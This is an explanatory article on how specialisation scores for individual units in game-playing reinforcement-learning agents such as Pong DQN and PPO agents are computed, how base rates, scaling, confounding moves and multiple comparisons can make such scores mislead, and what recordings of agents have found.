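# Neuron specialisation scores and situation-selective units in deep reinforcement-learning agents

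## What a situation-selective unit is

A situation-selective unit is a single element of a trained neural network that responds much more strongly in one kind of situation than in others. Researchers look for such units in game-playing agents, programs whose network receives the screen and picks the next move, and has learned to do so through trial, error and reward (reinforcement learning). They record the network while it plays, sort the recorded moments by situation, and rank the units by a specialisation score. In its simplest form, this score is a unit's mean output in one situation minus its mean output across situations.

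A high score can be taken to mean that the unit is the network's component for dealing with that situation. This is a strong claim, and whether the score supports it depends on what exactly the claim means, which is hard to discuss without knowing how such an agent works. The example here is Pong, one of the simplest Atari 2600 games and a standard test for these agents.

### Learning from reward

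In Pong, each player slides a paddle up and down near one edge of the screen and tries to send the ball past the other player. *Learning to Play Pong using Policy Gradient Learning* (Phon-Amnuaisuk, 2018) treats the game as a learning problem in which the agent moves its paddle up, moves it down or leaves it still at each step. The agent receives a reward of +1 when it wins a point, −1 when it loses one and 0 the rest of the time, and the game ends when one side has 21 points. Over a whole game, the agent therefore receives thousands of zeros and a few dozen nonzero rewards, which can come a second or more after the move that won the point.

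The usual remedy is to judge a move by everything that follows it. The return at step t is the sum of all rewards from then on, each one shrunk according to how far off it lies:

R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here r is the reward at a step, and the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a point won 60 steps from now adds 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, to the present return.

An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into probabilities for its possible actions. Its value estimate is the network's prediction of the return from the current moment on. In Pong, a good value estimate rises when the ball is about to slip past the opponent and drops when the agent's paddle is too far out of place to reach the ball.

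Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network (DQN) in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). A DQN has one output per action, which estimates the return if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. The agent takes the action with the largest output, so the network has no separate policy. For example, if the outputs for a frame are 0.41 for up, 0.36 for still and −0.20 for down, the agent goes up. During training, the agent also makes some random moves to discover alternatives. Training moves the output for the chosen action toward a better-informed estimate, which is the reward received plus γ times the largest output at the next step. The trained agent averaged 20 in Pong (points won minus points lost), compared with −3 for an expert human player and −20.4 for random moves.

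*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a training method called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. For Atari games, it used the network design from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016), in which the same layers feed both a probability for each action and a single value estimate. For the same frame, such a network might output 0.70 for up, 0.25 for still, 0.05 for down, and a value estimate of 0.40. Training compares the return after a move with the value estimate before it, then makes the move more probable if the return was higher and less probable if it was lower. PPO adds a limit on the size of this change. Its training objective stops improving once a move's probability leaves a narrow band around its old level (20 per cent either way, in one setting), which keeps a single batch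 of games from changing the policy drastically. PPO averaged a score of 20.7 on Pong.

A PPO agent uses its value output only during training. After that, it draws its moves from the action probabilities, so deleting the value output would not change how it plays. But the value and action outputs share the layers before them, so some units in those layers may contribute mainly to the value estimate. A DQN's outputs are not so cleanly divided, but a unit that raises all of them by the same amount changes the network's estimate of how well the game is going without changing the choice of move.

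### One frame's way through the network

The console produces a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. Preprocessing converts it to an 84 by 84 greyscale image and stacks it with the previous three frames, because a single frame shows the ball's position but not its direction. The network receives only this stack.

Many Atari agents use the network layout from *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), the fuller account of DQN. Its first layer is convolutional. It slides 32 small windows, each 8 by 8 pixels, across the picture in steps of 4 pixels. Each window has its own weights, numbers that training adjusts, and uses the same weights at every position. At each position, it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the products. Each window thus produces a 20 by 20 grid of numbers, a rough map of where its pattern occurs in the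 picture. The second and third convolutional layers, with 64 windows each, process the previous layer's maps in the same way. The third layer outputs 64 grids of 7 by 7 numbers, or 3,136 numbers in all.

In the fully connected layer that follows, each neuron takes a weighted sum of all 3,136 numbers, so it can combine information about the ball at one side of the screen with information about the paddle at the other. Some agents have a second fully connected layer before the outputs. A DQN outputs three or more action values, and a PPO agent outputs action probabilities and one value estimate.

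A unit, in what follows, is either one neuron of a fully connected layer or one channel of a convolutional layer, meaning one window together with its grid. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given input, or for a channel the grid of numbers. Before a weighted sum becomes an activation it passes through a ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), a rule that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

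activation = max(0, w·x + b)

where x stands for the inputs, w for the weights and b for a constant that training also adjusts. A sum of 2.1 stays 2.1, and a sum of −1.3 becomes 0. A ReLU unit can therefore be completely silent on a large share of frames. If those happen to be the frames on which the ball flies away, the recording looks very much like a switch.

### Whose situations they are

A situation is a class of game states labelled by a researcher, such as "ball approaching". The network never receives the label. It trains only on pixels and rewards, and neither marks off the approaching ball as a category, so the researcher needs a source of truth outside the network to attach labels. Atari games have a good one in the console's working memory, which is only 1,024 bits long and holds the full state of the game, as Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Atari Model Zoo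 for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Two successive ball positions from that memory are enough to tell whether the ball is moving towards the agent's side.

Even this simple label involves choices. Researchers have to decide how to label the pause between a lost point and the next serve, and whether a ball still deep in the opponent's half is "approaching" in a way that matters for play. Another researcher might divide the same frames into "paddle above the ball" and "paddle below the ball", and a unit that appeared selective under the first scheme could appear unselective under the second.

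Researchers also have to choose where the frames come from. An agent that wins 21 to 1 rarely sees the ball go past its own paddle, so recordings of its games contain almost no examples of that situation. *Arithmetic value representation for hierarchical behavior composition*, a study of mice and of reinforcement-learning agents moving about an arena, avoided the problem by feeding the network 100,000 random combinations of state and action. These include states the agent would seldom reach on its own, but some of the resulting averages therefore describe circumstances in which the agent never has to act.

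The idea of a selective unit comes from recordings of single cells in animal brains. In this line of work, which goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel in the 1950s, researchers study what makes a given cell fire. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) openly borrow the approach in *How Do You Act?* and run the same sort of experiment on a trained agent's network.

### Four claims about one unit

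Suppose that a unit in a Pong agent has a mean activation of 3.0 while the ball approaches and 0.5 while it recedes. It is natural to call this the approaching-ball unit. Such and colleagues did something similar with a "sub-detecting neuron" in an agent for the submarine game Seaquest, which they found by watching animated activations and looking up the patches of screen that drove the unit hardest. A name like that can carry any of four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

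1. The unit's activation differs between situations.
2. An observer can read the situation off the unit.
3. The agent's behaviour depends on the unit.
4. Researchers know which step of the computation the unit carries out.

A recording and a set of labels are enough to show a difference in activation. *Rastermap*, a paper on a method for sorting recorded neurons by the similarity of their activity, applies the method to all the units of a trained DQN playing Pong. The units fell into a sequence that repeated with each volley, and the part with the ball moving right was separate from the part with the ball moving left, so activation in this network differs with the ball's direction. But a unit can show such a difference without carrying any information about the ball. For example, if an agent moves its paddle mostly while the ball is approaching, a unit that responds to the paddle's motion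 would have a higher average activation for "ball approaching".

Reading the situation off a unit requires more than a difference in averages, because averages can differ while most individual frames look alike. The unit with means of 3.0 and 0.5 might output 0 on 80 per cent of frames in both situations, and on the rest output 15 in one situation and 2.5 in the other. Anyone who sees a 0 can then only guess where the ball is going. A prediction test can establish how reliably the unit indicates the situation. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), a paper on agents that play capture-the-flag, used such a test. For each labelled feature of the game, a simple learning procedure picked the unit and the threshold that best predicted the label over 100 recorded episodes, and the unit counted as "distinctly selective"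 if the accuracy exceeded 97 per cent. In Pong, one would guess "approaching" whenever the unit exceeds some cut-off and count the correct guesses. Even if every guess were correct, that would mean only that an observer can read the situation off the unit. Whether the rest of the network uses the unit depends on the weights that lead out of it, which could all be close to zero.

Testing whether an agent depends on a unit requires intervention, most simply ablation, which means removing the unit's influence and letting the agent play on. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives an example from Pong. Norton trained PPO agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights, so that only the later layers learned. In one expert agent, only 3 of the 64 units in the first fully connected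 layer were active to any extent. Norton scored each of the three by how far it separates the frames on which the agent goes up, goes down or stays still, relative to the spread within each group. Two units scored 0.724 and 0.801. The third scored only 0.014, so a search for units selective for the agent's moves would have missed it, yet removing it reduced the agent's result from +19.4 to +7.4.

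Losing one unit may well matter far less in the agents that Norton trained in full, which had 58 to 64 of their 64 units active, than in this agent, which had only three active units and so little to compensate for the loss. Even so, a unit's selectivity does not determine how much behaviour depends on it. Behaviour can depend on a unit with no selectivity at all. If a unit outputs 2.0 on every frame, later neurons will have adjusted to that constant, and removing it may disrupt their outputs. It can also happen that the ball's direction can be read from a unit without error, yet removing the unit changes nothing because other units supply the same information.

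Removing a unit can show that it matters but leave its role unclear, as also happened with Norton's third unit. Norton interprets it as a value encoder because its activation correlates with the value estimate at 0.516, but one of the other two units correlates at 0.513, so the correlation hardly distinguishes it. The value output plays no part in choosing moves, so the loss of twelve points after the removal must have come through the action probabilities. Norton's explanation is that the shared layer has to serve both outputs. That would explain why such a unit exists, but not why removing it harms play. Perhaps later units need its activation as a background level against which the other two make a difference, but the published figures do not settle this.

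The approaching-ball unit shows the same difficulty more plainly. Its activation might register the ball's direction, contribute to a forecast of where the ball will cross the paddle's line, or help set the paddle moving. All three are compatible with mean activations of 3.0 and 0.5, but the right test can distinguish them. For example, if the unit registers direction, its activation should stay the same wherever the agent's paddle is, whereas if it sets the paddle moving, its activation should vary with the gap between paddle and ball. Evidence for the unit's role in the computation therefore has to come from changing one feature of the scene at a time, tracing the weights into and out of the unit, and setting its activation by hand to see whether the paddle responds as expected for the proposed role. The unit may also have more than one role.

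## How specialisation scores are computed, and how the arithmetic can mislead

No single paper seems to have introduced the specialisation score for game-playing agents. Researchers in several fields use different formulas to compare a unit's activation in one situation with its activation elsewhere, and these formulas can rank the same units quite differently. The name is not settled either. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper on simple fully connected networks, the "specialization score" measures how well a neuron's weights line up with certain directions in the input, while a separate number measures how much of the neuron's activation comes from one group of inputs.

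Take an agent that plays a shooting game in a maze, and the situation "opponent in view". The usual procedure goes like this:

1. Let the trained agent play a number of episodes (complete games) and save every unit's activation on every frame.
2. Label each frame with its situation, using the game's internal state.
3. For each unit and each situation, average the activation over the frames with that label.
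4. Subtract the unit's average over all frames, because some units are highly active whatever happens.
5. Divide by a measure of how much the unit's activation varies.
6. Rank the units by the result.
7. Record fresh episodes and recompute the scores of the top units, without choosing again.

A channel's activation is a grid of numbers, so averaging its activity across situations requires first deciding how to reduce each grid to one number. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), a study of image classifiers, used the average over the grid. In a game, this can hide a channel's response to a small object. If a distant opponent raises one cell of a 7 by 7 grid to 4.9 and the other 48 stay at zero, the average is only 0.1. Taking the maximum instead would give 4.9, but it would also pick up any stray spike.

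The same trade-off exists in language models. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do research with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent a layer's activations using a few active features out of many. Each feature has one activation per token (a word or piece of a word). Averaging a feature's three highest activations in a text gave cleaner scores than using only the highest, because it reduced the effect of isolated spikes on control texts.

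The division in step 5 matters because the scale of a ReLU unit is arbitrary. Multiplying a unit's constant and incoming weights by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten, makes its activations and its undivided score ten times larger but doesn't change what later neurons receive.

Even when all seven steps are done correctly, the score can reflect the agent's own actions, as with the Pong unit that responds to the paddle's motion. Comparing only frames in which the agent takes the same action corrects for this. If the unit tracks only the action, the difference between situations will then disappear.

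Shi, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Joint sparse coding and temporal dynamics support context reconfiguration*, took this precaution with recordings from the brains of mice that had learned to sort striped patterns first by one rule and then by another. To find neurons whose activity differed between the rules, they used only patterns that called for the same response under both, so that they would not mistake a neuron involved in the response for one that registers the rule.

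### The base rate inside the score

Let m_in be a unit's mean activation in the situation, m_out its mean on all other frames, and p the base rate, the share of recorded frames that belong to the situation. The mean over all frames is a weighted average of the two:

m_all = p·m_in + (1 − p)·m_out

Subtracting this from m_in gives the score before any division:

S = m_in − m_all = (1 − p)·(m_in − m_out)

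The score is therefore the difference between the two means multiplied by the fraction of frames outside the situation, which does not depend on the unit. If a unit has m_in = 4 and m_out = 0.5 on two maps, the difference is 3.5 on both. On a large map, where an opponent is in view on 5 per cent of frames, the score is 0.95 × 3.5 = 3.325. On a small map, where an opponent is in view on 60 per cent of frames, it is 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4.

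Within one recording, this doesn't change the ranking of units for a single situation, because every unit's difference shrinks by the same factor. It causes problems when researchers pool several situations into one list or apply one cut-off to all of them. For example, a unit with a difference of 1.5 for a situation that fills 5 per cent of frames scores 1.425 and outranks the small-map unit, whose difference is 3.5.

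Comparisons over the course of training can also mislead. An agent that learns to seek out its opponents might raise the share of frames with an opponent in view from 5 to 60 per cent. A unit that never changed would then appear to lose more than half of its specialisation.

One way out is to report m_in − m_out, which is 3.5 on both maps. Another is to compare m_in with a mean that gives every situation equal weight. With K situations, the score becomes:

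S_equal = (1 − 1/K)·(m_in − average of the other situations' means)

Weighting situations equally stops the score from depending on how often each one occurs, but makes it depend on how many situations the researcher labels. With two situations, the unit scores 1.75. If the researcher splits "no opponent in view" into five situations and the unit's mean is 0.5 in each, its score rises to 2.92. Equal weighting also gives a situation with 40 recorded frames, whose mean is a rough estimate, as much influence on the baseline as one with 40,000.

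With either change, "everything else" is still a mixture of situations. In Norton's Pong agent with three active units, the units' average activations for "up" and "down" are 127.3 apart, and those for "up" and "still" are 107.2 apart, but those for "down" and "still" are only 20.5 apart. A comparison of "down" with the rest would therefore depend heavily on whether the rest is mostly "up" or "still" frames. Printing the mean for every situation next to the score is safer.

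### Every unit is specialised in something

Suppose that each frame has exactly one label, so that the situations divide up the whole recording. Multiply each of a unit's scores by the base rate of its situation and add them up:

Σ p_k·S_k = Σ p_k·m_k − m_all·Σ p_k = m_all − m_all = 0

A unit's scores, weighted by the base rates of their situations, always sum to zero, because the base rates add up to 1 and the weighted means add up to the overall mean, m_all. So unless all the scores are zero, at least one must be positive and at least one negative. For example, suppose a Pong unit has means of 2.0 while the ball approaches, 1.0 while it recedes and 0.5 between points, and these situations fill 45, 45 and 10 per cent of frames. The overall mean is 1.4, and the scores are +0.6, −0.4 and −0.9. Weighted by their base rates, the scores sum to 0.27 − 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.

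If a researcher assigns each unit to the situation where its score is highest, every unit whose means differ at all will be labelled as specialised, even one with means of 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99. A chart that sorts all 512 units of a layer into groups such as "attack units" and "retreat units" is therefore no evidence that the layer has such a division of labour. The sizes of the scores could be evidence, as could a comparison with what would be expected by chance.

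Ranking from the top down also misses units whose activation drops in a situation, which may be just as informative. *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this with a skill-neuron score that counts a reliable drop below a unit's usual activation as much as a reliable rise.

### Dividing by the spread

One might hope that step 5 would also remove the base rate, but this depends on which spread one divides by. Suppose that a unit's activation has a standard deviation of σ within the situation and the same outside it. Its variance over all frames is then:

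σ² + p·(1 − p)·(m_in − m_out)²

The second term comes from the difference between the two means. For the unit with means of 4 and 0.5 and σ = 1, the overall standard deviation is 1.26 on the large map and 1.98 on the small one. Dividing by it gives scores of 2.64 and 0.71, which increases the ratio of the large-map score to the small-map score from 2.4 to 3.7.

A score divided by the overall standard deviation cannot exceed √((1 − p)/p), where p is the base rate, the fraction of frames the situation fills. A unit reaches this maximum if it is fully on in the situation and fully off outside it. The maximum is 4.36 at a base rate of 0.05 and 0.82 at a base rate of 0.6. With a cut-off of 1, no unit can count as specialised in a situation that fills more than half of the frames, even if it tracks that situation perfectly.

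Dividing m_in − m_out by the spread within situations avoids these problems and gives 3.5 on either map. Norton used this kind of score for the Pong agent. The score can be misleadingly large for a unit that hardly varies within situations. If the unit's standard deviation is 0.001, a difference of 0.01 between the means gives a score of 10, so it makes sense to set a minimum spread or to check the raw difference as well.

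### Other ways to compare situations

The class selectivity index takes the situation with the highest mean and compares it with the rest:

(m_max − m_rest) / (m_max + m_rest)

Leavitt and Morcos took the class selectivity index from Morcos and colleagues (2018), who had adapted it from neuroscience. The index is (m_max − m_rest) / (m_max + m_rest), where m_max is the unit's highest class mean and m_rest is its mean across the other classes. It runs from 0, for a unit with the same mean in every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one class. For means of 4 and 0.5, it is 3.5/4.5, or 0.78. Rescaling the unit's activations does not change the index, and neither does changing the base rate, as long as m_rest stays the same.

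Because the index does not depend on scale, a unit with means of 0.004 and 0.0005 also has an index of 0.78. *SAEScientist-Bench* contains a similar case with a different score. One of the AI agents chose a feature for Portuguese text that looked very selective because it stayed at 0.00 on almost all control texts. But it averaged only 3.5 to 10.0 on Portuguese sentences, while the expert's choice averaged 14.4 to 19.4. On the benchmark's score, which is based on ranking a feature's activation against those of all other features, the agent's choice received 3.97 points and the expert's received 100.

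The index also depends on where zero lies. Adding 10 to every output of a unit changes its means to 14 and 10.5 and lowers its index to 0.14, even though the next layer could cancel the 10 by adjusting its constants. As Leavitt and Morcos note, a unit with some information about many classes also gets a low index. For example, a unit with means of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in six situations might distinguish all six, but its index is only 3/7, or 0.43.

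For units that can output negative numbers, the denominator may come close to zero and the index makes little sense. Barbosa, Cristani and colleagues (2017), in *Looking Beyond Appearances*, had such units in a network that recognises the same person in different photographs. They contrasted two sets of images, one that shows some trait (such as obesity) and one that does not. Their score averages two differences between the sets:

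- the share of images on which the unit's output is above zero in the first set, minus the same share in the second
- half the difference between the unit's mean activations in the two sets

The factor of one half keeps the second part between −1 and 1, because the units' outputs lie in that range. The base rate does not affect the contrast, because the comparison is with the other set rather than with all images.

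Shi and colleagues used a measure that takes into account how much a neuron varies within a situation. Their context tuning index starts from a neuron's responses to individual patterns. D_across is the average absolute difference between a response under one rule and a response under the other, and D_within is the average absolute difference between two responses under the same rule. The index is:

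(D_across − D_within) / (D_across + D_within)

The score approaches 1 when the two rules differ far more than the patterns within a rule, and falls to 0 or below when they do not. Shi and colleagues kept the top 10 per cent of neurons for each rule and trained a simple classifier to identify the rule in force from the activity of samples of these neurons. The classifier was right about 82.6 per cent of the time, and did worse with neurons picked at random.

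Two invented units with the same mean outputs show how these measures differ. A steady unit outputs exactly 4 when an opponent is in view and exactly 0.5 otherwise. A bursting unit outputs 40 on 10 per cent of frames with an opponent in view and on 1.25 per cent of frames without one, and outputs 0 on all other frames, so its means are also 4 and 0.5. The context tuning index is computed here from single frames. Informedness is the share of "in view" frames above a threshold plus the share of other frames below it, minus 1.

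| Measure | Steady unit | Bursting unit |
|---|---|---|
| S at a base rate of 0.05 | 3.325 | 3.325 |
| Class selectivity index | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Difference in share of frames with output above zero | 0 | 0.09 |
| Context tuning index for "opponent in view" | 1 | −0.24 |
| Informedness at the best threshold | 1 | 0.09 |

The measures that use only means cannot separate the two units. The share of frames with output above zero ranks them in the wrong order, because the steady unit is never at zero. The context tuning index separates them well, but for the bursting unit it depends on which situation is used to compute D_within. With "no opponent in view", the index is +0.63, because the unit is almost always silent in that situation.

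Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures to the same units of AlexNet, an image classifier. The class selectivity index and precision (the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that belong to one class) both gave misleadingly high values. The most selective units missed many images of their class, responded to many images of other classes, or both. Precision can mislead because it is calculated from only 60 images. The study used 721,536 correctly classified images from 1,000 classes, or about 720 per class, so a unit could have a precision of 100 per cent and still respond to only 60 of the 720 images in its class.

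*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) matches units with logical formulas. It scores each match by dividing the number of frames on which the unit fires and the formula is true by the number on which at least one of the two holds. In an agent that lands a spacecraft, one unit scored 0.984 for "left leg and right leg on the ground", and another scored 0.999 for a longer formula about altitude and speed. High scores are easier to get for common situations. A unit that fires on every frame gets a score equal to the fraction of frames on which the formula is true, so it would score 0.9 for any formula true on 90 per cent of frames.

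Some situations vary continuously, such as the distance to an opponent, and dividing them into "near" and "far" loses information. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) studies agents that judge which way a cloud of dots is drifting. For each convolutional unit, it fits a straight line to mean activity against motion strength, separately for leftward and rightward motion, and uses the fits to determine the unit's selectivity.

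*Visual Radial Basis Q-Network* (2022), which studies agents in a first-person shooting game, uses a simple score, the absolute difference in a unit's activation between two frames. This shows that the unit responds differently to the two frames, but not which of the many differences between them is responsible.

### Rare situations and accuracy

A researcher can also score a unit by how accurately a threshold on its activation predicts the situation. This avoids the problem with means, but the score still depends on how often the situation occurs. If it occurs on 2 per cent of frames, always predicting "absent" is 98 per cent accurate. The 97 per cent criterion in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* is therefore demanding for common features but would be meaningless for one this rare, unless the test frames contain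 the feature more often than ordinary play does.

A unit might exceed its threshold on 90 per cent of the frames where the situation is present and on 1 per cent of the frames where it is absent. If the situation fills 2 per cent of frames, the unit's accuracy is 98.8 per cent, hardly better than the 98 per cent scored by always answering "absent". If the situation fills half of the frames, the accuracy drops to 94.5 per cent. The unit would therefore pass a 97 per cent criterion only in the first recording, where always answering "absent" would also pass.

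Gale and colleagues recommend measures from signal detection, including informedness, which is the hit rate plus the share of absent frames correctly classified as absent, minus 1. This unit scores 0.90 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.89 at any base rate. Always giving the same answer scores 0, because it is right on all frames of one kind and none of the other.

Informedness does not measure how likely a single alarm is to be correct. Suppose a unit fires in 90 per cent of the frames where a situation occurs and in 1 per cent of the others. If the situation occurs in 2 per cent of frames, correct alarms make up 1.8 per cent of all frames and false alarms 0.98 per cent, so about 35 per cent of alarms are false. If it occurs in half of all frames, only about 1 per cent of alarms are false. A later neuron that relied on this unit alone to detect a rare event would often respond when the event was absent, so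 papers should report the share of false alarms alongside informedness.

### How much could be chance

Recordings of play contain far fewer independent observations than frames. The capture-the-flag agent acts 15 times a second, so an opponent who stays in view for two seconds adds 30 frames of nearly the same scene. If a unit's activation barely changes during each such encounter, 6,000 frames with an opponent in view amount to about 200 independent observations. The usual formula for the standard error of a mean divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of observations. With a standard deviation of 1, it gives 0.013 for 6,000 observations and 0.071 for 200, so a researcher who counts each frame as an observation will overestimate the precision of the mean more than fivefold.

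Barbosa and colleagues' image set for obesity contained 4,000 pictures, but all of them showed one of the same two computer-generated people, in varying clothes and poses. A unit that had learned to recognise these two people would have scored as well as one that responds to body shape. Their test on new images guards against this. From another 36,000 images, which showed 18 different people, they found the ones that most activated the ten highest-scoring units, and most of these were of obese subjects. They would have learned little from testing on held-out images of the same two people. For game agents, the equivalent is to hold out whole episodes, preferably including some on unfamiliar maps.

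To find out what scores arise by chance, researchers often shuffle the labels and recompute everything. When Shi and colleagues did this for their classifier, its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, the level expected by chance with two rules. Shuffling game frames one at a time breaks up the long runs of similar frames, so the shuffled averages vary too little and almost any real score looks exceptional by comparison. To preserve the runs, researchers can attach the labels of one episode to the activations of another, or cut each recording into blocks longer than a typical encounter and exchange the labels of whole blocks. The share of shuffles that yield a score at least as high as the real one is then a fair estimate of how easily chance could produce it.

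If a label applies to whole episodes, a permutation test may have few ways to shuffle the labels. Suppose an agent plays ten episodes, five on a dark map and five on a bright one. There are only 252 ways to choose which five are labelled dark, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/252, however many frames the episodes contain.

The other problem is the number of comparisons. With 512 units and 6 situations, a researcher computes 3,072 scores. By chance alone, about 154 of them would pass a test at the 5 per cent level. Similar units tend to pass or fail together, which does not change this expected number but can make the actual number in any one recording far higher or lower. The highest of 3,072 chance scores will typically be around three and a half standard errors above zero, which would look striking if reported alone.

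The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. Each score must then be so high that chance would produce it less than once in 61,440 tries, and estimating such a probability by shuffling takes at least that many shuffles. Another method needs fewer shuffles. It records the highest score among all units and situations after each shuffle, and counts a real score as significant if it exceeds this maximum in 95 per cent of shuffles. This also allows for similar units, since each shuffle applies to all of them at once.

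Passing such a test only means that the difference is probably not zero, and with enough episodes even a difference of 0.01 will pass. Fresh episodes give a better estimate of its size, because top-ranked units owe their rank partly to luck. For example, if the scores of 3,072 units were pure noise with a standard error of 0.2, the top unit would score around 0.7 in the first recording but, on average, zero in the next.

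### Dormant units, a comparison within the layer

A different score with a similar look comes from Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to know how much of an agent's network is in use, so they compared each unit with its neighbours:

s = (unit's mean absolute activation) / (average of this quantity over all units in the layer)

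Sokar and colleagues call a unit dormant if its score is at or below a threshold, which they set to 0.1 in most of their experiments with a method for reviving such units. They describe the scores as adding up to 1 within a layer, but by their formula the scores average 1, so a threshold of 0.1 means a tenth of the layer's average activity. They found that the share of dormant units grows as DQN agents train, and they attribute this mainly to the network's changing training targets. In image classifiers, the share rose when they repeatedly shuffled the labels during training and fell when they kept the labels fixed.

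The dormant-neuron score is computed without separating frames by situation, so it can conflict with a specialisation score. Suppose a unit outputs 4 in a situation that fills 2 per cent of frames and 0 everywhere else. Its class selectivity index is 1, the highest possible, but its mean activation is only 0.08. If the layer's average is 1, the unit counts as dormant at a threshold of 0.1. Sokar and colleagues' method periodically gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so it would erase this unit's specialisation.

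Activation size can also be a poor guide to how much a unit contributes, since large outgoing weights can make up for small activations. According to Norton's *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), Liu and colleagues (2025) made the related objection that activation-based measures of dormancy lose statistical power in more complex architectures. They proposed measuring dormancy by the size of a unit's gradients, which determine how training adjusts its weights.

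In Norton's experiments, even a plain count of active units can depend heavily on the input. The agents are of the same kind as the earlier Pong agent with three active units. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, so the inputs to the first trained layer are large and vary little from screen to screen. A unit's weighted sum therefore tends to have the same sign on every screen. If the sum is always negative, the unit outputs zero and receives no training signal, so it stays silent. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, the number of active units rose from 3–6 of 64 to 59–63, in the same game and with the same random layers. Norton had previously taken this number as a measure of a game's complexity, and withdrew that conclusion.

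In these counts, a unit was active if its weighted sum was positive on at least 1 per cent of the screens. A unit that responds only to an event that appears on 0.5 per cent of screens would count as inactive, and a researcher who dropped inactive units before computing specialisation scores would miss it.

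## What recordings of agents at play have found

Few published recordings of game-playing agents include a strict specialisation score. Some researchers compare a network's activity between moments of play and describe the differences. Others start from a labelled feature of the game and look for the unit that predicts it best. Both approaches have found units whose activity differs clearly between situations. But the agent's moves, its prospects and the look of the screen tend to change along with the situation, so a recording alone doesn't show which of these a unit responds to.

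### Whole games, sorted by activity

The recordings in *Rastermap* cover four Atari games: Pong, Space Invaders, Seaquest and the racing game Enduro. The researchers took ready-trained agents, a variety of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns for each action, and had each one play ten episodes of its game. They recorded units from all layers and sorted them in five steps:

1. Rescale every unit's activation to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
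2. Group units with similar activity into 100 clusters.
3. For each pair of clusters, measure how closely the activity of one resembles that of the other up to ten time steps later.
4. Line up the clusters so that similar ones are neighbours and those that fire earlier come first.
5. Place the units along this line and average them in groups of 50 for display.

The sorting uses no labels. The researchers looked at the finished picture and compared it with what was on the screen at the time.

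In Pong, activity followed the repeating sequences mentioned earlier, with one stretch for each direction of the ball. Smaller differences between volleys corresponded to smaller differences in activity. Play in Space Invaders and Seaquest is less repetitive, and the sequences were looser. In Enduro, the race passes through day, night and weather such as fog and ice, and a mostly separate group of units was active in each condition. A few units, generally in the later layers, were active in more than one condition.

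Because step 4 puts earlier clusters first, the method is biased towards showing sequences. However, it produces one order for all ten episodes, so this bias can't explain why the same sequence returns with every volley in Pong. The ball's movement could explain it, because the grids of the convolutional layers are rough maps of the screen. If the recording treats each grid position separately, the positions along the ball's path will respond one after another. The network would only need to register where the ball is to produce this sequence.

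The averaging in step 5 can make selectivity look cleaner than it is. Suppose 50 units each have a mean activation half a standard deviation higher by day than by night, and their other fluctuations are independent. Nobody could reliably tell day from night from one unit alone. Averaging all 50 shrinks the fluctuations by a factor of √50, or about 7, so the same difference amounts to 3.5 standard deviations and the average appears to switch between two levels. The Enduro picture is therefore good evidence about groups of units but weak evidence about any single one. The paper recommends the method as a first look, followed by proper measurement.

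### Selectivity that belongs to something else

Suppose a Pong unit has a mean activation of 3 when the ball is near the agent's paddle and 1 when it is far away. It looks like a near-ball unit. Now suppose that its activation is in fact 5 whenever the agent moves up and 0 otherwise, and that the agent moves up on 60 per cent of near frames and 20 per cent of far frames. Splitting the frames by move gives these means:

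| Frames | Ball near | Ball far | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent moves up | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Agent does anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All frames | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 2 |

For each move, the unit's activation is the same whether the ball is near or far. The difference of 2 exists only because the agent moves up more often when the ball is near. The move is therefore a confounder, a third variable that is related to both the situation and the activation and creates a link between them.

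Real cases are more likely to be mixed. If the unit also added 0.5 whenever the ball was near, its overall mean would be 3.5 when the ball was near and 1 otherwise, and the difference within each kind of move would be 0.5. The move would then account for 2.0 of the total difference of 2.5.

The table shows only that the unit carries no information about the ball's distance beyond what the move already carries. It doesn't show whether the unit responds to the move or causes it. If the unit sometimes fired when the ball came near, and its firing always made the agent go up, the numbers would be exactly the same. Timing can help a little in separating these cases. The agent's previous move is visible in the stacked frames and can drive the unit, while the next move is an output of the network and can only be a consequence of the unit's activity, or of something that drives both. It therefore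 makes sense to split the frames by the previous move and by the next one separately.

Splitting frames by move can also fail to remove confounding when the agent draws its moves from probabilities. Suppose another unit's activation is always five times the probability of moving up. If that probability is 0.6 on every near frame and 0.2 on every far frame, the unit's activation is 3 on near frames and 1 on far frames, whichever move the agent draws. Splitting by the drawn move therefore leaves the full difference of 2, even though the unit's activation depends only on the policy.

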